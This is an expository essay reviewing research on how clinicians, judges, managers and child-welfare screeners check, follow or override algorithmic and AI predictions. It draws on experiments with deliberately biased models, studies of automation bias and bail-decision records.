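People who believe they know how a system works have little reason to look for missing parts. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The fall was larger for devices and natural phenomena than for facts such as the names of capital cities, and people judged their knowledge of procedures and film plots fairly accurately.

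A doctor who thinks she knows why the system rates a patient as low-risk may find a step she can't fill in when she tries to write down how each reading affects the chance of an emergency. However, the study showed only that participants became less sure of themselves, not that people who find a gap in their own explanation can also find one in someone else's. A doctor could still write an account that seems complete and convincing but leaves out the same factor as the system.

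Experts and beginners also differ in which parts of a system they mention. *Metacognition in action as a possible explanation for stock-flow failure* (Aşık and Doğança Küçük, 2021) reports that a 2007 study by Hmelo-Silver and colleagues found that most of the differences involved invisible or indirect processes. Beginners tended to describe direct causes, which left their picture incomplete. One example of what they miss is groundwater, an unseen part of the water cycle.

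An experienced doctor should therefore be better than a student at noticing that a discharge plan ignores a slow, invisible process such as fluid building up in the lungs, but only if it is a process doctors already know about. Even that knowledge isn't always enough, since the mechanics knew about ignition systems and still allowed too little for them.

### When people do infer an unseen cause

Even babies seem to infer causes they can't see. Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005), in *Secret Agents*, showed 10- and 12-month-olds a beanbag flying over a wall and landing on a stage. A hand then appeared on the side the beanbag had come from or on the opposite side. When it appeared on the opposite side, the babies looked longer, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise. They apparently expected something that could throw a beanbag to be where the beanbag had started.

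Schulz and Sommerville (2006), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, showed four-year-olds a toy that lit up when someone used a switch. If the switch worked only some of the time, the children tended to conclude that something hidden was interfering. To stop the toy from lighting up, they then chose a device that the experimenter had been hiding. In experiments by Luhmann and Ahn (2007), adults similarly thought an unseen cause was more likely to be present when an effect occurred without the cause they could see.

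In all these experiments, something happened that the visible causes didn't explain. The people studying fault trees got no such signal, because they never saw a car fail to start for a reason missing from the tree. A doctor approving a discharge usually doesn't get one either. She may become suspicious if the patient returns, but by then she has already made the decision.

Surprising advice can also lead a doctor to a missing factor. If the system recommends discharge for a patient who looks ill, she may wonder what information it has that she doesn't, open another page of the record and find the steroid that explains the white-cell count. She has no such reason to look when the advice is what she expected, so an omission is especially hard to notice when it leads her and the system to the same wrong answer.

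People can also infer a hidden cause where there is only chance. The children acted as if an intermittent switch must have a hidden cause. But if a system correctly gives each of 100 patients a 4 per cent risk of readmission, about four will be readmitted. A doctor who looks for a missing factor behind each one will probably find something, such as an anxious relative or a missed appointment, and may start refusing sound discharges because of it. Twelve readmissions would be a much better reason to look, since a correct forecast would produce that many by chance less than one time in 1,000.

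### Prompts that make people look

Brenner and colleagues gave students one side of each of two cases. Half the students only predicted the vote, while the other half first rated whether they expected the missing side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than those they had read. Predictions made from the plaintiff's side and from the defendant's side differed by 7.1 votes without the rating question and by 2.7 votes with it. On average, students rated the missing side as only slightly weaker, so those who were not asked had apparently failed to think about it rather than underrated it.

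The "all other problems" branch in the fault tree was also a prompt, but it had much less effect. It reminded people that something might be missing but did not identify it, whereas the students reading about a lawsuit knew exactly what was missing and could guess most of its content. Although the two tasks differ in other ways, the comparison gives a hospital some reason to prefer a specific notice, such as "this estimate does not take into account who the patient lives with", to a general warning that the system may be incomplete.

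A more general prompt can still make people's confidence more accurate. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters and colleagues (2017) had people answer trivia questions and judge the chance that each answer was right. Those who thought more about what they didn't know were less overconfident. Asking people to list unknowns before judging their confidence reduced overconfidence substantially, and by more than asking them to consider why the other answer might be right. The prompt lowered confidence only on subjects where people had been overconfident. That is an important advantage over simply telling a doctor to be more doubtful, which would also make her reject sound advice more often. But trivia questions have known answers, and people who can't remember a fact usually know that there is one to remember.

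Another popular remedy is the *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and then explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who promoted the method, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, who counted and classified the reasons people gave for an event but did not test whether the reasons were correct. They found that people gave more reasons when they treated the event as certain, and that it mattered little whether they imagined it in the past or the future. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the experiment did not show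 that the participants had found its real weaknesses.

Prompts can also make people too suspicious. If spelling out a possibility makes it seem more likely, a doctor who lists ten ways a discharge could go wrong may overestimate the risk, even if all ten are real. A hospital testing such a prompt would therefore need to count both the bad recommendations its doctors caught and the sound ones they rejected.

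## Experiments on people checking a model's predictions

Some experiments give people a model's answer, occasionally a badly wrong one, and measure whether they correct it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four of these, in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side.

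Everyone saw eight facts about each flat, including its floor area, number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and distance from the subway. Most people also saw a prediction from a simple statistical model. In some versions the model used all eight facts, and in others only the floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some people saw the formula, which added \$350,000 per bathroom and \$1,000 per square foot. Others saw a *black box* model, which showed its predictions but not how it calculated them. For almost every flat, all versions gave the same prediction, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

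The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 for each of the four versions and 250 who had no model. They practised on ten flats and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

On the ten ordinary flats in the test, people who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they did not follow those predictions significantly more closely than people with the eight-fact black box followed theirs. All the groups with a model did better than the group without one, but they would have done better still if they had copied the model's predictions.

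The last two flats had odd layouts. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. An extra bathroom is worth less in a flat with one bedroom than in a flat with four, but the model left out this interaction. It added \$700,000 for the invented flat's two extra bathrooms and so priced that flat far too high. The two-fact model did not use the number of bedrooms, so anyone checking it could see relevant information on the screen that the model did not use.

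People corrected the model, but not enough. On the real flat with two bathrooms, people with a model got closer to the sale price than the model did, but not as close as people who never saw a model. On the invented flat, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who had the black box. The reported test statistics imply a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers varied). In a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation.

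### Why the formula made errors harder to catch

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people. Someone reading a table of numbers has less attention left for the flat and may not notice the third bathroom. They also considered *anchoring*, in which people stay too close to a number they have already seen. Participants who knew the formula could accurately guess the model's inflated price, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. Those who couldn't see the formula apparently assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that its price would be lower.

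In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve flats themselves before they learned that there was a model. This time, people who saw the formula corrected the model's errors about as well as people who didn't. Pricing the flats first may have made them look at each flat carefully, but it also gave them their own estimates as anchors.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, separated the two explanations by dropping the step where people guessed the model's prediction. The harm from the formula reappeared, at about a third of a standard deviation, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. Some participants saw a red message when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the model's bad prices, and among them the formula no longer made a significant difference.

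This fits the overload explanation, because people who overlooked the layout would only need it pointed out. But the message also asked people to take the layout into account, which could have changed their estimates whatever the cause of the error. The message appeared only on flats that the model had overpriced, so the experiment did not test whether such messages also lead people to reject good predictions about unusual flats.

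Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases. Such a model could alert a doctor to a strange combination among her forty measurements, but not to a factor missing from the data.

Showing more of a complicated model may make the overload worse. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-fact formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at pricing ordinary flats. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the results of their planned tests. Still, it gives a hospital little reason to expect a list of forty weights to help. The participants were laypeople working on one kind of problem, and clinicians might be better at spotting an absurd answer in their own field.

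### Clinicians given biased advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial published in 2023. In the trial, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians had each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, so they could have made the diagnosis without help.

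According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, each clinician judged two cases alone and then six with a model's advice. For three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. One such model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model. Clinicians working alone were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

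| Accuracy with advice from | No explanation | With a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| The standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| A biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased advice did far more harm than the standard advice did good. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as bone density, which is a sign of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant this to be obvious and was surprised that it seemed to make no difference. The heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of accuracy, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't quite rule out a useful effect. A gain at the upper end would restore most of the accuracy lost to the bias.

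To interpret a heat map, the clinician also has to notice that the bright area is bone, realise that bone density reflects age, and conclude that the model is basing its estimate on the patient's age. A sentence such as "this estimate depends mainly on the patient's age" might be easier to reject, but the trial did not test one. The clinicians took part through an online survey, where wrong answers harmed nobody, and they were younger than average.

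Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of it. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

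Part of this gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones. Some of the deference may also have been reasonable, since ten correct suggestions in a row are grounds for trusting the next one. But even the most experienced readers, who could see the images themselves, misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users become more likely to accept an AI system's output as it gets harder to check independently. If so, people would check a judgement least when it depends on many interactions, which is also when their own unaided reasoning is weakest.

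Experts can benefit from a model's predictions without gaining much more from explanations of them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent when they worked alone to 87.7 per cent when they saw an AI system's predictions. It was 88.5 per cent when they also saw an explanation, but this further improvement was not statistically significant.

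### Knowing something the model doesn't

The clinicians in Jabbour's trial could not question the patients, so they had less chance to use private information than a doctor on a ward has. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied how people use such information when they have it. They suspected that people average their own estimate with the algorithm's using fixed weights, whether or not they have private information, which they call *naïve advice-weighting*.

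Suppose the system puts the risk of readmission at 4 per cent for each of two patients, which is correct for patients who take their tablets. The doctor is worse than the system at weighing forty measurements, and from those alone she would say 8 per cent for each. But she knows that the second patient has stopped taking his heart tablets, which adds 10 percentage points to his risk, so she estimates 18 per cent for him.

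| Estimated risk | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| The system's estimate | 4% | 4% |
| The doctor's own estimate | 8% | 18% |
| The average of the two | 6% | 11% |
| The system's estimate, corrected for the tablets | 4% | 14% |
| The right answer | 4% | 14% |

Averaging is wrong for both patients. The doctor should have kept the system's estimate for the first, because she had no information that the system lacked. She should have moved further from the system's estimate for the second.

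Changing the weight does not solve this. Let $m$ be the system's estimate, $e$ the doctor's error in weighing the recorded data, $d$ the effect of the private fact, and $w$ the weight she puts on her own estimate. Averaging gives

$$(1-w)\,m + w\,(m+e+d) = m + w(e+d),$$

while the right answer is $m + d$. Her error is therefore $we - (1-w)d$. For the first patient $d = 0$, so the best weight is zero. For the second $e = 4$ and $d = 10$, so the best weight is five-sevenths, which would raise the first patient's estimate to almost 7 per cent. If she instead adds $d$ to the system's estimate, her error in weighing the measurements never enters the answer.

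In the first of three experiments, people forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, much as Balakrishnan and colleagues had expected. This raised their prediction errors by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, making the algorithm's inputs transparent reduced errors by 25 per cent, even when the algorithm was a black box. In a third, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging their own forecasts with the algorithm's, and to depart from it only because of their private information. This reduced errors by 34 per cent.

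These results are compatible with the experiments on flats, where transparency did harm. A doctor can see from a list of inputs whether the system already has information about the tablets. A table of weights adds little to that and gives her many more numbers to read.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much an algorithm's forecast should be adjusted for information the algorithm did not use, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves, using simplified mathematical models, that this gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors. A hospital's form could therefore include the question "How much should this estimate change because of information the system didn't use?" instead of "What is your estimate?"

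The doctor still has to judge the size of the correction, and a bad guess about the tablets could add more error than averaging would. The example also assumes the system handles the recorded data perfectly. If its estimate for the first patient is instead 3 points too low and hers is 3 points too high, averaging gives the right answer. So a hospital should discourage averaging where it has good evidence that the system weighs the recorded data better than its doctors do.

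People also have trouble when their information overlaps with the system's. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight relative to their own information and failed to allow for the correlation between the two. If a doctor's and a system's judgements are both based on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they were based on different features. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI system alone, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the system. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, presents a mathematical model in which the benefit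 of advice depends partly on how much information it adds to what the person already has.

Agarwal's radiologists used AI advice too little, while the clinicians in Jabbour's trial followed bad advice. Giving all advice the same weight would produce both mistakes, since people who always move halfway towards the advice go too far when it is wrong and not far enough when it is right.

### When the pair beats both of its members

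*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance.

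How well people and models did together depended on the type of task. When people chose between fixed options, as a doctor does when accepting or refusing a discharge, the pair did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did 0.19 better. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

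The result depended even more on whether the person or the AI system was better alone. On average, the pair beat both members by 0.46 when the person was better, and fell short of the system by 0.54 when the system was better. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both outcomes, with the same interface and an AI system that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. In recognising birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the pair 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the pair 69 per cent, four percentage points below the system alone.

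If people and the system made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on about 95 per cent of the birds and 88 per cent of the reviews. A checker who always knew which to believe would reach those figures. The pairs came close to that limit on birds and fell 19 points short on reviews.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer. Predicting and checking can be separate abilities, but they seem to go together in these experiments, probably because most participants had no information the system lacked and often couldn't trace the reasons for its answer, so they could only compare that answer with their own. Human review did worst where the system was better than the people checking it, which is discouraging for a hospital that buys a system because it outperforms the doctors there.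 The results varied a great deal between experiments, though, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

### Trials with language models

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled experiments on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI system alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so they may have missed some of the agents' mistakes. But the pattern matches the 2024 result, and the two analyses have almost no experiments in common.

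Explanations made no significant difference in the earlier analysis, but in the later one people gained more from AI that gave explanations. This gain could occur without anyone becoming better at catching errors. If a system is usually right, people who are persuaded by its explanations to follow it will score higher on average, but they will also be persuaded when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors.

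*AI Consilium* also summarises three randomised trials with physicians. In the first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, though GPT-4 alone did well on the same cases. In the second, on decisions about treatment and care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. The third, published in 2026, compared physicians who used an AI system for a first opinion with others who used it for a second. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the system alone.

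*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of how a language model's errors affect physicians' diagnoses. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's suggestions. For one group, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. That group averaged 73.3 per cent, and the group with sound suggestions averaged 84.9 per cent. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three would be about 23 points. A newsletter is a weak source for these numbers, and it also gives the reduction as 14 points, although the two averages differ by 11.6.

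A warning about specific cases may help here, as it did with the flats. In a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on how three other language models rated the recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The same group got both aids, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The traffic light would fail if all the models made the same mistake, for instance because they all lacked a crucial fact.

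These trials mostly tested diagnosis from written cases. Much less is known about whether people can check a model's claim about cause and effect, such as "this drug will shorten her stay". *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that fluent explanations make a language model's output seem more credible, and that automation bias could amplify any lack of caution about causes. But its experiments tested language models, not the people who would check their claims. The trial of treatment decisions is more relevant, but it scored physicians' answers to written cases, and no patient received the treatment they recommended.

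## Records of officials, doctors and managers overriding algorithms

In an experiment, the researcher decides how often the model is wrong, and participants know their mistakes will harm nobody. Judges, doctors and managers also overrule formulas at work, and some of the results are on record.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared how well clinicians predict a person's behaviour by weighing up the information in their heads with how well a clerk can predict it by putting the information into a formula. In the twenty or so studies available to him, the formula almost always did at least as well. But he also gave clinicians their best argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on a Friday night. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore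 the formula. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to have built them into one, but their effect on a trip to the cinema is obvious.

A fact like this is very valuable, but people can easily overestimate how often they have one. Suppose the professor has a broken leg on one Friday in 100 and goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of the others. The formula always predicts that he will go, so it is right on about 89 Fridays. A colleague who overrules it only for the broken leg is right on about 90. If she also overrules it on nine other Fridays because he looks tired, and tiredness doesn't affect whether he goes, she is right on only about 83. Each override for a broken leg adds one correct prediction and each override for tiredness loses 0.8 on average, so she does worse than the formula if she overrules it for tiredness more than five times for every four broken legs.

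Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies that compared clinicians with formulas. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the clinicians were clearly better in only eight studies. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, even though an interview might be expected to reveal unusual facts that a formula leaves out. However, most of these clinicians were making their own predictions, not deciding when to overrule a formula.

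*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) cites work by Meehl and Grove's group as part of the extensive evidence that models predict better than people, but warns that human decisions often determine whether anyone sees the outcome.

### The people whom judges keep in jail

An American bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on whether the defendant seems likely to return to court and stay out of trouble. If the judge jails him, nobody learns what he would have done at home, just as nobody learns how a patient kept in hospital would have fared at home. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

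A researcher testing whether an algorithm would make better decisions than a judge can look up what defendants did after release only if the judge released them. If the algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed, there is no record of what he would have done. Assuming that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record can make him look safer than he was, because the judge may have jailed him for something the data don't include, such as threatening a witness.

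Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared judges with an algorithm without having to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released. They used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a court's rota sends 100 defendants to a lenient judge and 100 to a strict one, more or less by chance, so the two groups are alike. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 fail to return. The researcher then has the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the 90 people the lenient judge released. If 6 of those 10 are among the 18 who failed to return, jailing all 10 would have left 80 people free, with 12 failures. The algorithm would have jailed as many people as the strict judge, with three fewer failures.

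Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut failures to appear in court in New York City by up to about a quarter without increasing the number of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to about 42 per cent without increasing failures to appear.

The method gives the algorithm some help, because the lenient judge chose the first ten people to jail and may have used information that the algorithm lacks. The comparison is therefore fair only if lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using such information. The method also can't test an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge does.

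### Judges who overruled the algorithm

The New York judges never saw that algorithm's advice, so they weren't checking it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges who did see an algorithm's advice, in 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The report also contained facts the algorithm didn't use, such as details of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and sometimes an officer's note about mental illness or a threat to a victim. Judges overruled 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

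A judge might overrule the algorithm just because she wants to release more people than its designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85 per cent of defendants, they estimated how many people would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 85 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

The researchers still needed to know how the jailed defendants would have behaved. Because defendants reached judges more or less by chance, the researchers could plot each judge's release rate against the share of that judge's released defendants who misbehaved, then extend the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. They did this for all defendants and again for those at or below each of a range of risk scores. For the lower scores, some real judges released almost everyone, so the researchers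 had to extend the line only slightly.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69 per cent did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to jail. On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, to about 16 per cent.

The claim that the judges did worse than random choice is much less certain. They released 83 per cent of defendants, of whom 15.9 per cent misbehaved, and the extended line implies that 14.7 per cent would have misbehaved if everyone had been released. On these figures, about 9 per cent of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, so the judges had jailed the safer people. But the 14.7 per cent estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the rate for the jailed defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20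 per cent. If the rate for all defendants were 16 per cent, the judges would on average have done no worse than chance. The gap between judges and algorithm is much more certain, at nearly five times its standard error.

Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the rate of misconduct. That rate covers only people who are free, however, and total misconduct would have risen from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 defendants.

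### The judges who did better

The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, probably not just by luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after allowing for noise.

To find out what the better judges were doing, the researchers trained a new model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the information that the original algorithm had. The parts of a judge's decisions that her imitation can't reproduce contain useful information if she outperforms it, and are mostly noise if she does worse. The better judges outperformed their imitations, while the others did worse than theirs, although both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar in the data.

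In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the others said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges became more likely to jail low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

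These comparisons are rough. The researchers counted a judge as "high-skill" if the estimated chance that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent, so the group may include judges who probably did worse. Former police officers were less likely to be in the group, but this was the only statistically significant result among the eight characteristics tested. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by luck about a third of the time.

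The judges had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the report. They usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and which the defendant attended by video. A doctor who examines her patient has a much better chance of finding a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks. But the better judges apparently found useful information in a report that all of them received, so having access to information the algorithm lacked wasn't enough.

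### Managers and doctors

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had begun to test applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the results but could hire whomever they liked. Among managers with similar applicants, those who went against the test more often made worse hires, judged by how long the new workers stayed. If these managers had mostly been acting on something valuable they noticed in interviews, their hires should have stayed longer. The finding describes managers who made many exceptions, and some of those exceptions may have been good.

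Angelova and colleagues mention two studies of doctors with different implications. Abaluck and colleagues found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors have strong reasons to get their own family's treatment right and know far more about these patients than about most, so these departures may reflect expertise, as Angelova and colleagues suggest, though they could also reflect overconfidence.

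### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did considerably better. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that combined hundreds of items about the family into a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's estimated risk of removal from home was high enough, the tool marked the call for "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

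A software fault meant that parts of a family's history were sometimes treated as zero, so some of the scores shown to workers were wrong, though most were right or close to it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores for 11,802 calls and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the correct scores.

The workers' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, better than the displayed scores. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent an investigator to almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and to around 30 per cent of the rest. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, workers were about as likely to investigate however low the displayed score was.

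These workers weren't ignoring the tool, although someone who ignored it and read the family's file would produce the same pattern. Before they had the tool, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls that it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards 71 per cent. They seem to have combined the score with the other information they had, without spotting the fault in the software.

The workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all the calls that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. For lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates. This may have been deliberate caution, since missing a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary visit. But people don't always err towards caution. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland,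 where other people's mistakes had made some recommendations incorrect. Judges tended to discount sentences that were mistakenly too long but to go along with ones that were mistakenly too short for violent offences.

So far, "correct" has meant the score the tool would have calculated without the fault, but that score could also be wrong about a family. The investigators' findings give some independent support to the workers' choices. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score and for 15 per cent of the others. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the calls that the workers turned down, which is the selective labels problem again.

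De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still open the original records, which contained the history the software had lost. The workers had also learned to do the job before the score was introduced. The tool gave no reasons and did not list its inputs. A list might have exposed the zeros or persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the file.

The error was easy to correct in one respect, because the missing facts were in a file on the worker's computer. If the tool had had the right facts but weighted them badly, the workers would have needed to weigh them better themselves, which most of the bail judges couldn't do.

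### Asthma in the pneumonia data

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts that one model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients.

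The model's predictions were accurate only while doctors kept treating patients the same way, as with the confounded forecasts in the example of the two hospitals. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, those patients would have lost the care that made the predictions accurate.

The doctors could catch this error because the rule was short enough to read and contradicted something they all knew. They also knew how hospitals treat asthma patients, so they could work out where the rule had come from. Dawes found that experts are good at knowing whether a variable should raise or lower a risk, and this check required only that knowledge.

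A neural network trained on the same patients predicted deaths more accurately, but nobody could see how it made its predictions. It had presumably also learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The researchers could have corrected that, but they decided not to use the network on patients because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody would notice. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up the effects of single variables and some pairs of variables, and shows each effect as a graph. Asthma again appeared to protect patients. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason.

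In the experiments on flat prices, by contrast, showing people the model's formula made them worse at catching its mistakes. They had to use the formula while judging a series of flats, whereas the pneumonia researchers were studying the model itself and had time to examine it and consult doctors. A hospital can arrange this kind of review before it starts using a system, and correcting one bad rule fixes the advice for every patient the rule applies to. A doctor who sees only "low risk" beside an asthma patient's name may never learn that the model treated asthma as lowering his risk.

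The asthma rule is famous because someone caught it, and nobody has counted similar rules that went unnoticed. Doctors would probably miss a similar rule about a variable they have no strong expectations about, such as a slightly raised sodium level. They could also reject a true pattern because it surprises them.

The people who noticed the broken leg, the lost family histories and the problem with the asthma rule already knew the relevant fact from a source other than the model, and knew how it should change the prediction. The bail judges seldom had such a fact. They also never found out how the people they jailed would have behaved if released, so a judge with a bad rule of thumb about out-of-state addresses could apply it for years without learning that it was bad.

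### What records of overrides cannot establish

People also follow or overrule an algorithm for reasons unrelated to whether they think it is right. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can presumably defend the decision more easily if the algorithm had recommended release.

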